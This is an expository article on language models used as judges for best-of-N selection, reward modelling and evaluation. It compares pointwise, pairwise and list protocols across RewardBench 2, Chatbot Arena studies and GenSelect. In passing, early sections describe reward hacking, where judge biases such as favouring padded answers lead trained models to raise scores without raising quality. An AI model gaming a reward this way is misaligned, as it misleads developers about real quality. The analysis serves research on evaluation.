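# Language models as judges that choose the best of several responses

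## Three ways to ask a model which response is best

A language model can write many different responses to the same prompt, and the good ones then have to be picked out. People can do this, but it is slow and costs money. Developers now leave much of the work to a second model, called a judge, which may be an ordinary language model instructed to assess responses or a model trained only to score them. The responses to a prompt that a judge chooses among are called candidates.

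Judges have three main uses. In reinforcement learning, a training method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, the judge supplies the reward. In best-of-N, a model generates N candidates and the system keeps the one the judge picks, which can improve the answers without changing the model. In evaluation, researchers add up a judge's verdicts over many prompts to rank systems. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), adds a fourth use, filtering model-written text for later training.

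A judge's mistakes have different effects in evaluation and in reinforcement learning. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one by repeating its items in other words. Two of the three judges they tried, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, rated the padded answer above the original 91.3% of the time; GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These models are old, but the error is still a useful example. In an evaluation, it raises the ranking of a wordy system. In reinforcement learning the effect is worse, because training would keep rewarding padding until the model padded everything. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the general point that optimisation can amplify even a small systematic bias in the scores. *RARE* (2026) notes that when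 a judge works from a list of criteria, training on an incomplete list can permit reward hacking, in which scores rise but quality does not.

Best-of-N has its own version of the problem, because adding candidates raises both the chance that at least one is right and the chance that one is wrong in a way the judge overrates. Liu and colleagues call this over-optimisation, and several methods in their survey are designed to limit it.

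Majority voting chooses the most common final answer among the candidates, without using a judge. It takes little computation and suits mathematics, where a program can tell whether two answers match. It is of little use for essays, and it fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one. A judge can in principle still choose a correct candidate in that case, which is why majority voting is the usual baseline for a judge to beat.

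### The three protocols

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, sort judging methods by how many candidates the judge reads at once. In pointwise scoring the judge reads a single candidate and gives it a score or a yes/no verdict. A minimal prompt would be:

> Here is a question and one answer. Explain briefly how good the answer is, then rate it with a whole number from 1 to 10.

The system sends this prompt once for each candidate and keeps the highest score. No call contains any trace of the other candidates.

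In pairwise comparison the judge reads two candidates together:

> Here is a question with two answers, A and B. Explain which is better and why, then finish with "A", "B" or "tie".

In list selection the judge reads three or more and names the best:

> Here is a question with four answers, numbered 0 to 3. Compare them, then finish with the number of the best one.

Some judges rank the whole list instead. One such judge in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, ranks four responses, and a program converts the ranking into scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Best-of-N uses only the top-ranked response. In a related technique, the model combines the candidates into a new response. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses only selection, partly because developers can check every candidate in a fixed set for correctness before training begins, whereas each merged response needs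 a new check.

Li and colleagues warn that the protocols are not interchangeable. A judge may give one response 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also be inconsistent with one another, since a judge can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

When a prompt shows several candidates together, the judge may prefer one because of its place in the order, which is called position bias. The size of the bias depends on the judge and the format. A simple remedy for pairs is to try both orders. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, and declared a winner only if the same answer won both times; otherwise they recorded a tie. Trying every order soon becomes impractical for longer lists, since four candidates have 24 possible orders and sixteen have about 21 trillion. Researchers instead shuffle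 the list and accept the remaining bias, or repeat the selection over a few shuffles and take a vote.

### From comparisons to scores

The idea of getting numbers out of comparisons is much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), was interested in qualities that nobody can measure with an instrument, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same observer, shown the same two specimens on different days, will sometimes reverse the verdict. Thurstone treated the impression that a specimen makes as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The proportion of occasions on which one specimen wins then gives the distance between the two typical values. In the simplest of his five cases,

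$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\, x_{12}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the specimens on the scale and $x_{12}$ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of verdicts for the first. If the first specimen wins half the time, $x_{12}$ is zero and the two are level. If it wins 76% of the time, $x_{12}$ is about 0.71 and they lie one unit apart, a unit being the ordinary spread of impressions for one specimen.

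That simple case assumes that seeing one specimen doesn't affect how good the other looks. Thurstone knew this was an approximation. He wrote that an unusually fine specimen probably makes the one beside it look worse, though he expected the effect to be slight for handwriting.

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative of this model, and it is their version that most reward models use. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two responses. The probability that a person prefers A is

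$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred to both leaves the percentage the same, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

A scalar reward model is a language model modified to produce such scores. Developers usually replace the last layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on pairs of responses for which people have marked a preference, adjusting it to make those preferences as probable as possible under the formula. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the score of the preferred response, $r^-$ is the score of the rejected one, and $\sigma$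 is the S-shaped function on the right of the equation above. The model scores each response separately, both in training and in use, and the two scores are combined only in the formula. A scalar reward model of this kind is therefore a pointwise judge, even though its training data come in pairs.

A generative reward model writes out its assessment first. *IRPM* (2026) sets down the pointwise form as a product of two probabilities:

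$$p(c, s \mid x, y) = p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x, y, c)$$

Given the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, the model writes a critique $c$ and then a score $s$ that depends on all three. A second run may produce a different critique and so a different score. *IRPM* uses this variation by rewriting the Bradley–Terry probability as an average over scores sampled independently for the two responses.

Other generative judges answer yes or no when asked whether a response is correct, and the system takes the probability of "yes" as the score. This allows finer distinctions than a whole-number score, but much of that precision can be lost when the judge reasons in writing first. *RRC* (2026) trained a similar pointwise judge and found that its verdicts after written reasoning were close to deterministic, so they did little to separate responses of similar quality. Generative models can also compare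 pairs or select from lists, which the usual scalar model cannot do. Liu and colleagues report that, in direct comparisons on reasoning tasks, generative models typically beat scalar models built on the same language model, particularly in best-of-N, though writing out their reasoning makes them slower.

### Four candidates, three of them level

Suppose a user asks, "How many days after 3 March is 17 April?" The correct answer is 45. Candidate A counts 3 March itself and gets 46. B gets 45. C says only "about six weeks". D treats March as having 30 days and gets 44. A, B and D set out their working neatly.

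A pointwise judge reads the four responses one by one and scores them 8, 8, 7 and 8. The scores are reasonable, since C is the least useful answer. But the other three are tied, so the system has to pick among them at random and finds B, the best response, one time in three. Picking at random without a judge would find B one time in four, so the four calls to the judge improve the odds only slightly.

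A pairwise judge would be asked which of A and B is better, then which of A and D, then B and D, and so on. Since 46 and 45 cannot both be right, seeing them side by side gives the judge a reason to look for the line where the two calculations differ. A list selector would get all four responses at once and return the number of the one it chose. The list-selection prompt in *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) has the judge make this kind of comparison by first grouping the solutions by final answer and explaining the contradictions between them.

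The example favours comparison. A judge comparing the two responses could still overlook the slip in A, or choose A because it comes first. The tie in the separate scores also arises partly because the judge can only write whole numbers. Before it writes "8", a language model has given some probability to 7 and some to 9. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) average the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities. A might then score 7.9 and B 8.2, which breaks the tie even though the judge still hasn't seen the two responses together. Real judges do produce ties, and how much these matter depends on how often they occur. When a comparative judge beats a pointwise one, some of its lead may come from having to choose, and that part would shrink if the pointwise scores were finer.

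The cost of comparison depends on how it is organised. For sixteen candidates the arithmetic is as follows.

| Method | Calls to the judge | Candidates read, counting repeats | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Every pair, one order | 120 | 240 | 1 |
| Every pair, both orders | 240 | 480 | 1 |
| Knockout tournament of pairs | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| List selection | 1 | 16 | 1 |

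The number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2, so it roughly quadruples each time the number of candidates doubles. A knockout tournament, in which only the winner of each match goes on, needs far fewer comparisons. Every match removes one candidate, so sixteen candidates need only fifteen matches. However, each round has to wait for the results of the last, and a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the winner depends on which two meet first.

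List selection needs only one call, but all the responses have to fit in it. QwQ-32B, one of the models that Toshniwal and colleagues used, can handle 40,960 tokens (word fragments), including its own reasoning, and they found it hard to fit more than sixteen solutions at a time. For larger sets, they run a tournament of lists. With 64 candidates, a tournament of pairs takes 63 matches in six rounds, while lists of up to sixteen take five calls in two rounds. Using lists therefore takes much less computation when the model writes pages of reasoning for each verdict.

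### What counts as accurate

The natural measure for best-of-N is top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the judge's first choice is the correct or highest-rated candidate. An accuracy figure means little without knowing how many candidates there were and how many of them were good, because these determine what a random pick would score. If only one candidate is correct, a random pick scores 50% with two candidates, 25% with four, and about 6% with sixteen. If three of four are correct, it scores 75%.

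A judge's accuracy in a knockout falls below its accuracy on pairs as the number of responses grows. Suppose a judge picks the right answer from a pair 80% of the time. In a knockout of four with one correct candidate, that candidate has to win twice, so it survives 64% of the time if the matches are independent. In a knockout of sixteen, it has to win four times, and with the same judge it survives 41% of the time. Both figures are still well above chance.

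Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, show how raw percentages mislead. They asked seven language models about the election manifestos of parties in Japan and South Korea. When asked which of four parties put most weight on an issue, the models were right 58.1% of the time, while the best fixed guess would have scored 22.2%. When asked to place one party on a four-step scale, with credit for landing one step off, they scored 58.8%, but a constant answer would have scored 80.7%. The models could therefore compare parties but could not reliably place a single party on the scale. They were recalling facts, not judging text in front of them, so the result is at most an analogy for judging responses.

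### Three factors that tend to travel together

Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper, an early systematic study of language models as judges, compared pairwise comparison with pointwise scoring from 1 to 10, which they called single-answer grading. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, gave preferences between the answers. On the first-turn answers, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts 85% of the time by either method, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted as a third possible verdict, agreement was 66% for pairwise comparison and 60% for single-answer grading, compared with 33% for random verdicts. On this evidence, the two methods differed mainly in how they handled close calls. Using human preferences as the reference may favour pairwise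 comparison, however. Attia and Chudziak observe that when research of this kind has no other reference, nobody can tell whether comparison is easier for the judge or merely closer to how the reference was produced.

Both prompts in that study name the same properties for the judge to consider, including helpfulness and accuracy, and ask for a short explanation before the verdict. They differ in whether the judge reads one answer or two, and therefore in the form of the verdict. Many later comparisons are less tidy, because judges can differ in three respects that aren't necessarily related.

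A judge can have three features. With the joint view, it reads more than one response at a time. With deliberation, it produces reasoning before it gives a verdict. With aspects, it assesses responses by named properties such as factual accuracy or logical soundness. A scalar reward model that gives one overall score has none of the three. The pointwise prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) calls for a brief explanation and lists factors to weigh, so it has deliberation and aspects but not the joint view. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes a judge that reads a response next to a reference response and returns a separate score on each criterion. This judge has the joint view and aspects, but need not write out any reasoning. The *GenSelect* prompt has all three features.

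Replacing a scalar reward model with a list selector that reasons about aspects changes all three factors at once, so any of them could explain a gain in accuracy. Most experiments change only one or two factors, and each of those in the following sections is evidence only about the factors it varies.

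## Choosing one response out of four: RewardBench 2 and a Chatbot Arena study

Many tests measure whether a judge prefers the better of two responses, which is easier than finding the best of several. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to best-of-N. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, so a random pick scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so a judge is less likely to have been trained on them.

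| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Reach a wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model should decline | Comply with it |
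| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Several acceptable answers | Several unacceptable answers |

Some wrong responses are easier for a judge to spot than others. In Focus, the wrong responses answer a version of the prompt that a language model slightly altered. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945; the wrong responses discuss its effects on the environment, diplomacy and public opinion. Without reading the others, a judge can see that such a response doesn't answer the question. In Math and Factuality, a wrong response may look as good as the right one until the judge finds the error, so seeing the candidates together could in principle help more.

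The researchers checked every Math example by hand. For Factuality, they relied mostly on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and discarded the roughly 30% of cases on which the two disagreed. The "correct" labels in that domain are therefore based mostly on agreement between the two models.

The Ties domain has its own scoring rule. A typical prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers, and a good judge should have no strong preference among them. The rule tests whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If a judge gives red 8.1, green 7.9, violet 7.6 and brown 5.0, the gap is 2.6 and the spread is 0.5, so it passes both tests. If violet had scored 5.5, the judge would pass only the first test. The rule needs a score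 for every answer, which a judge that only picks a winner doesn't provide.

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models do at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among sixteen responses to prompts from seven other test sets, and the quality of the chosen responses correlated with the RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less well. When used for training, reward models with quite different scores produced similar results, and some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the model being trained.

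### Two prompts and one published score

Malik and colleagues tried two judging prompts on each generative judge. With the first, called list selection, the judge receives all four responses and picks the best. With the second, it rates one response at a time from 1 to 10, so it needs four calls per benchmark prompt. If the correct response ties for the top rating with one other, the judge earns half a point; with two others, it earns a third, and with three, a quarter. Picking at random among the tied responses would earn the same score on average.

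The main table covers many judges, but it can't be used to compare list selection directly with pointwise scoring because it gives only the better of the two results for each judge. The researchers chose this rule, which is sensible for a leaderboard, because nobody had settled on the best way to prompt a judge and they wanted to give each model its best chance. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5, but the table doesn't show which prompt produced that score, and the other prompt could have given 79 or 60. Averaging over many judges doesn't help, since every entry is the higher of two scores.

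The researchers found that judges tend to give the same rating to several of the four responses, which is the weakness in the previous section's date-counting example. This suggests that ties made judges less accurate when they gave ratings, but the researchers don't report a tie rate or how many judges did better with each prompt.

The top scores in the table predate the judges of 2026, so they are of historical interest. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, came first with 84.1. LMUnit, a language model judge with 72 billion parameters, came second with 82.1. Both score each response alone, so a judge could lead this benchmark without comparing responses directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the Skywork model in Math (89.8 to 77.6) but lower in Focus (80.5 to 98.4). These judges differ in size and training as well as protocol, so the protocol may have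 had little to do with either result.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* compares the formats on the same 13 models, all weak ones with at most 8 billion parameters. It tests them on four of the domains, leaving out Safety and Ties. On average, the models found the correct response 17.3% of the time when rating responses one at a time, 19.7% when comparing pairs, and 21.0% when ranking all four together. All three averages are below the 25% expected from random picks. Bad judgment alone would not normally lead to scores below chance, so a likelier cause is that ties or unusable replies counted as failures, especially as each reply was limited to 512 tokens.

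Results also varied widely between models. Mistral 7B went from 7.9% with separate ratings to 30.6% with the full list, while Qwen3 8B fell from 32.2% to 15.3%. When five of the small models had to choose among sixteen responses written by one model, separate ratings did better than either form of comparison. The best method in the paper also scores each response separately. The small model guesses the instruction behind a response, and the score is based on how many words the guess shares with the real instruction. This method averaged 34.5% on the four domains. Showing more candidates at once therefore doesn't reliably improve the choices of judges this small.

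### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Top-1 accuracy treats all wrong choices alike, although a near-miss harms a user much less than a bad response. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses a measure that accounts for this difference. Its 5,000 prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Each prompt has four candidate responses from Meta's Llama models: two from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. The candidates are therefore often close in quality. GPT-5 scored each one separately from 0 to 100, and the candidate with the highest score was selected. Each candidate also has a reference score between 0 and 1, which stands for its true quality.

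Landesberg's measure, recovery, is the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{chosen} - \text{random}}{\text{best} - \text{random}}$$

Here "chosen" is the average reference score of the responses the judge picks, "random" is the average for random picks, and "best" is the average for perfect picks.

If one prompt's four candidates have reference scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, a random pick averages 0.7 and a perfect judge gets 0.9, so the most a judge can add is 0.2. If the judge gives its top score to the first two candidates and the system picks between them at random, the average is 0.8, and recovery is (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.7), or 50%. A judge that gives all four the same score has a recovery of zero. A judge that gives its top score only to a candidate with a reference score of 0.6 has a recovery of −50%, which is worse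 than picking at random.

GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. In the example, that would mean an average of 0.742, barely above the 0.7 from picking at random. Its top-1 accuracy was 31.6%.

The usual check on a judge, its correlation with reference scores over all responses, would have missed the problem. GPT-5's correlation in the study was 0.47, and Landesberg observes that developers often take a figure around 0.5 as a sign that a judge is safe to use. But a judge can reach a high correlation just by giving higher scores on prompts that tend to get good responses. For example, an easy prompt might have four candidates with reference scores from 0.86 to 0.92, and a hard one four candidates with scores from 0.36 to 0.42. A judge that gives 90 to every response to the first prompt and 40 to every response to the second would have a correlation above 0.99, but it would be useless for best-of-N because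 it gives every candidate for a prompt the same score.

The Arena data have a milder form of this pattern. Differences between prompts make up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores to remove these differences, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Landesberg estimates that a judge would need a correlation of about 0.42 after this subtraction to capture half of the possible gain.

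The origin of the reference scores is a weak point. Landesberg took them unchanged from an earlier data release. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 4,961 Arena prompts and five matching sources of responses, and names GPT-5 as the source of the reference labels. If the later study used those labels, its results measure agreement with a language model, not with human votes. The judge and the reference would also be the same model, so the low recovery would partly reflect how poorly two sets of scores from one model agree on similar responses.

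Results also vary widely between judges. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg tested five other judges that also scored each response separately. Recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2's figure may be inflated if a closely related model supplied the reference scores. Still, a weak result for one pointwise judge does not show that pointwise scoring is weak in general.

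### Ties, and whether comparison breaks them

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. It gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, whereas the reference scores were tied in 16%. Landesberg reports that at least two candidates shared the top score for 99% of prompts, so the final choice among them was random.

How often this happens depends heavily on the candidates. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, where most wrong responses have a definite fault, separate scores tied in only 19.4% of pairs and recovery was 86.7%. When Landesberg added pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response to the Arena test, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at telling the similar responses apart. A benchmark with obviously bad candidates can therefore make a judge look much more useful than it will be in practice, where one model usually writes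 all the candidates. When Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini judge four responses to each prompt, all from one Llama model, the scores tied in 69.4% of pairs and recovery was 2.2%, but the trial had only 24 prompts.

A tie can mean that the judge detects no difference, or that it detects one too small for its scale. To find out which, Landesberg had GPT-5 assess 7,000 pairs of responses twice. The first time, GPT-5 scored each response separately, and the higher score won. The second time, it compared the two responses directly and answered A, B or tie. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. With a tie counted as half right, agreement with the reference scores rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of the pairs, one response is plainly unhelpful. These pairs raise the recovery figures, but both methods used the same pairs.

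Most of the improvement came from pairs of responses that GPT-5 had given equal scores when it judged them separately. In 3,662 of these pairs, the reference scores favoured one response, and GPT-5 chose that response 78.5% of the time when it saw both side by side, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. By rough arithmetic, these pairs account for about 17 of the 20 points of extra agreement. GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many responses it had scored equally, but the test doesn't show whether it needed to see both responses to do so or only needed a finer scale.

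With four candidates, the evidence for comparison is contradictory.

| Test by Landesberg | Judge | Size | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four candidates, some pairs compared | GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Four candidates, all six pairs compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
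| Four candidates, all six pairs compared | GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The second test reuses comparisons from the first and counts how many each candidate won. Almost no prompt has comparisons for all six pairs of candidates, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. In the last two tests, the judge compared every pair. It chose worse responses than when it scored each one separately, and it used more than twice as many tokens.

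Landesberg concludes that comparison helps only when the judge is accurate enough on the pairs it is given. Position bias may also have made the pairwise results worse, since six calls cover each pair in only one order. However, the two complete tests are small, and the 40 prompts were probably much easier than the main benchmark, since GPT-5's 79.8% recovery with separate scores is nearly four times its recovery there. These two tests are a reason not to assume that an advantage on pairs will carry over to a choice among four, but they are too few to show that it usually won't.

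### Finer scores without comparison

If ties cause much of the trouble, a developer could try to get finer scores from a judge that still reads one response at a time. Rescaling the scores afterwards does not help, because any rescaling that keeps their order also keeps the ties. Landesberg tried adding the length of the response, which broke ties, and recovery rose by 2.6 points on average across five judges. However, the judges' accuracy at identifying the better of two responses fell by 3.7 points, so the extra information has to concern quality.

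A judge may give the same response 8 on one run and 7 on the next, so the mean of several runs can fall between whole numbers. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested this averaging on 1,753 RewardBench 2 prompts, excluding the Ties domain. They used the official rating prompt, which asks for a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10, and switched off the models' longer hidden reasoning. They also tried adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters in each domain. For Math, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate.

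The table below shows the results for GPT-5.4. The last column divides the number of correct choices by the number of prompts without a tie. This assumes that the tie rate is the share of prompts with no single winner.

| Scores per response | Added sentence | Correct | Tied | Correct where there was no tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 71.7% | 20.4% | 90% |
| 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 17.4% | 90% |
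| 8 | No | 81.5% | 4.5% | 85% |
| 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 3.2% | 86% |

Averaging eight scores and adding the sentence removed more than four-fifths of the ties and raised accuracy by 11.9 points. The best judge in the study was a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 85.8% accuracy with both techniques. Using it this way cost 1.3 times as much as a single round of scoring with GPT-5.4, while eight scores from GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as a single round. Three scores were enough for about 70% of the gain.

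Part of the improvement comes from how Lail and Markham count ties. They mark every tie as a failure, whereas the official rule gives partial credit. Averaging broke the ties that single scores had left on about 16 of every hundred prompts, and it raised the number of correct choices by just under ten. But random picks would also have got some of those 16 right. If each tie had been between the correct response and one other, random picks would have got eight right, and averaging would have gained only about two points under the official rule. It would have gained more if the ties involved more responses or left out the correct one. The falling numbers in the last column fit this reading, since the tied prompts were harder than the rest and the judge made more mistakes once it had to decide them.

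The added sentence is a fairly clean test of judging by aspects, because the judge still reads one response and writes a short explanation. It added 3.0 points with one score and 2.1 with eight. With one score, the gain came mainly from Math, which rose from 61.2% to 73.2%, and Safety, which rose from 87.3% to 90.6%. Precise instruction following fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, which is within the margin of error. The judge also learns from the sentence which kind of fault separates the right response from the wrong ones. It might not have this hint in ordinary use, where a deployed system would have to work out the kind of fault for each prompt.

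A scalar reward model outputs a decimal number, so its scores are already fine-grained. Lail and Markham's 85.8% is not comparable with the Skywork model's 84.1, because their totals count every prompt equally while the official total counts every domain equally. Weighting the Skywork model's domain scores by the number of prompts in the same five domains gives about 89%, which is higher than any of Lail and Markham's judges. This 2025 model reads each response once, without seeing the others, so its result makes a strong case for pointwise scoring. Repeated scoring may therefore be a way for general-purpose judges to make up for a weakness that specialised judges do not have.

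Developers can also get a finer score from a single call by taking the probability-weighted mean described in the previous section. Wang and colleagues compared this mean with the single most likely score on MT-Bench and the original RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt. They gave half credit for ties, so breaking a tie helped only if the judge then chose correctly more often than chance.

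On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores, from 1 to 9, tied in 17% of cases. The mean scores from the same calls picked the better response in 72% of those ties, so rounding to a whole number had discarded useful information. Overall accuracy rose from 84.0% with the most likely score to 88.0% with the mean. Asking for scores from 1 to 99 did not help, as ties rose slightly to 20% and the accuracy of the most likely score fell to 81.7%. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 used about 20 of its 101 possible values, which looks like the same behaviour.

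This experiment gives the clearest estimate of how much finer scores narrow the gap between scoring and comparison. When GPT-4o compared the two responses directly, in both orders, it was right 89.7% of the time using its most likely verdicts and 90.5% using the probability-weighted mean. Comparison led scoring by 5.7 points when both methods used the most likely output and by 2.5 points when both used the mean, so finer scores closed a little over half of the gap. On MT-Bench, the lead shrank by slightly less than half, from 5.1 points to 2.7.

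The rest of the lead may come from seeing both responses, though other differences between the prompts could contribute. Ranking a whole list had a similar advantage over separate scoring. When GPT-4o ranked six responses to each MT-Bench prompt in one call, it put 86.8% of the pairs in the right order, against 83.2% for the means of separate scores. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores on RewardBench. Their means were right 79.3% of the time, while its best result from any form of comparison was 76.8%.

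All the GPT-4o figures above come from judges that gave their verdict without an explanation. Written reasoning makes the mean less useful. When GPT-4o explained its verdicts, the spread of probability across the scale shrank by more than half, and the accuracy of the mean on RewardBench fell from 88.0% to 87.4%. Lail and Markham's method avoids this by sampling eight explanations, which may lead to different scores, but the system has to generate all eight.

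There are no results for either technique on the Arena prompts, where ties were most harmful and comparison raised recovery on pairs by 40 points. If finer scores closed about half the gap there too, a pointwise judge would recover roughly 40% on those pairs. But the Arena responses are closer in quality than most of those in RewardBench, so their mean scores may differ by little more than noise.

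## Choosing among up to sixteen mathematics solutions at once: GenSelect

Competition mathematics is a cleaner test of selection than open-ended chat because the final answer is objectively right or wrong. Majority voting is also a strong alternative there. Toshniwal and colleagues designed GenSelect for this setting. It uses a reasoning model, which is trained to think at length before answering, to perform list selection. In their tests, the same model writes the solutions and chooses among them.

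A reasoning model can write many pages, including false starts, so another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, summarises each solution before the judge sees it. In early trials, giving the judge the full reasoning brought no significant benefit over summaries, which take up much less of the prompt.

The judge then reads up to sixteen summaries in one prompt. It groups them by final answer, explains the contradictions between the groups and discards solutions with clear errors. It checks the rest for accuracy, logical order, completeness and the handling of special cases. Finally, it compares the remaining solutions for efficiency, clarity, sophistication and robustness, and gives the number of the best one. Some of these qualities have little to do with correctness and don't affect the test score, because solutions with the same answer get the same mark.

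With 64 candidates, the judge picks a winner from each of four groups of sixteen, and a fifth call decides among the four winners.

### The test on 256 problems

The test set has 60 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and 196 from the HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. QwQ-32B generated 64 solutions to each problem. The last column below shows the recovery measure from the previous section, where 0% matches a random pick and 100% a perfect one.

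| Method | Correct | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 60.0% | 0% |
| Scalar reward model | 66.8% | 27% |
| Majority voting | 68.4% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B, pointwise | 69.1% | 36% |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% | 48% |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4% | 53% |
| Perfect pick | 85.2% | 100% |

The scalar reward model has 72 billion parameters, more than twice as many as QwQ, but it still did worse than choosing the most common answer. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which did not resemble QwQ's solutions.

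The comparison between GenSelect and the pointwise judge is the most useful one here because it holds two of the three factors nearly fixed. Both judges are QwQ-32B, both reason before the verdict, and both prompts name aspects such as accuracy, logic and completeness, but only GenSelect views several solutions together. The form of the verdict also differs, since the pointwise judge answers yes or no. Toshniwal and colleagues sampled several verdicts per solution, but a few yes/no verdicts can produce only a few different scores, so many of the 64 solutions probably tied.

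The gap between the two methods is 3.0 points, or about eight problems. How strongly this suggests that GenSelect is better depends on how often the methods disagreed. If they disagreed on 20 problems and GenSelect won 14, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. If they disagreed on only eight and GenSelect won them all, chance alone would rarely produce such a split.

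DeepSeek-R1-0528, a stronger reasoning model, also gained eight problems, going from 84.0% with majority voting to 87.1% with GenSelect. This second gain makes luck a less likely explanation. For this model, the judge chose from groups of eight, and the researchers repeated the selection 32 times in shuffled orders and took a vote. The same procedure gave 73.0% for QwQ, so 32 repeats did no better than eight. Almost all the gains came from the harder HMMT problems. On the AIME, neither model gained more than one problem overall.

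### Writing more solutions or judging the ones there are

Judging solutions takes computation that could be used to write more of them. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore compared two systems that used the same number of model runs. One used every run to write solutions and took a majority vote, while the other used half its runs to write solutions and half for GenSelect.

| Model runs | QwQ, all writing | QwQ, half judging | DeepSeek, all writing | DeepSeek, half judging |
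|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| 16 | 66.8% | 69.5% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 71.9% | 84.4% | 87.1% |

At every budget, QwQ did better when some of the runs went to judging than when all of them went to solutions for a vote. Four solutions and four rounds of judging did slightly better than a vote over 64 solutions (69.5% to 68.4%). With DeepSeek, judging got one fewer problem right than voting at the smallest budget, but four and then seven more at the larger ones. The number of runs is only a rough measure of compute, because it leaves out the summaries and counts a long selection prompt the same as a short problem. Judging also can't start until the solutions are finished.

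In five of the experiment's six comparisons, writing more solutions did not work as well as running the GenSelect judge. This suggests that the judge, a reasoning model, does more than solve the problem again and pick a candidate that agrees with its own answer. If it did only that, each run of the judge would amount to one more solution, and writing more solutions should have worked about as well.

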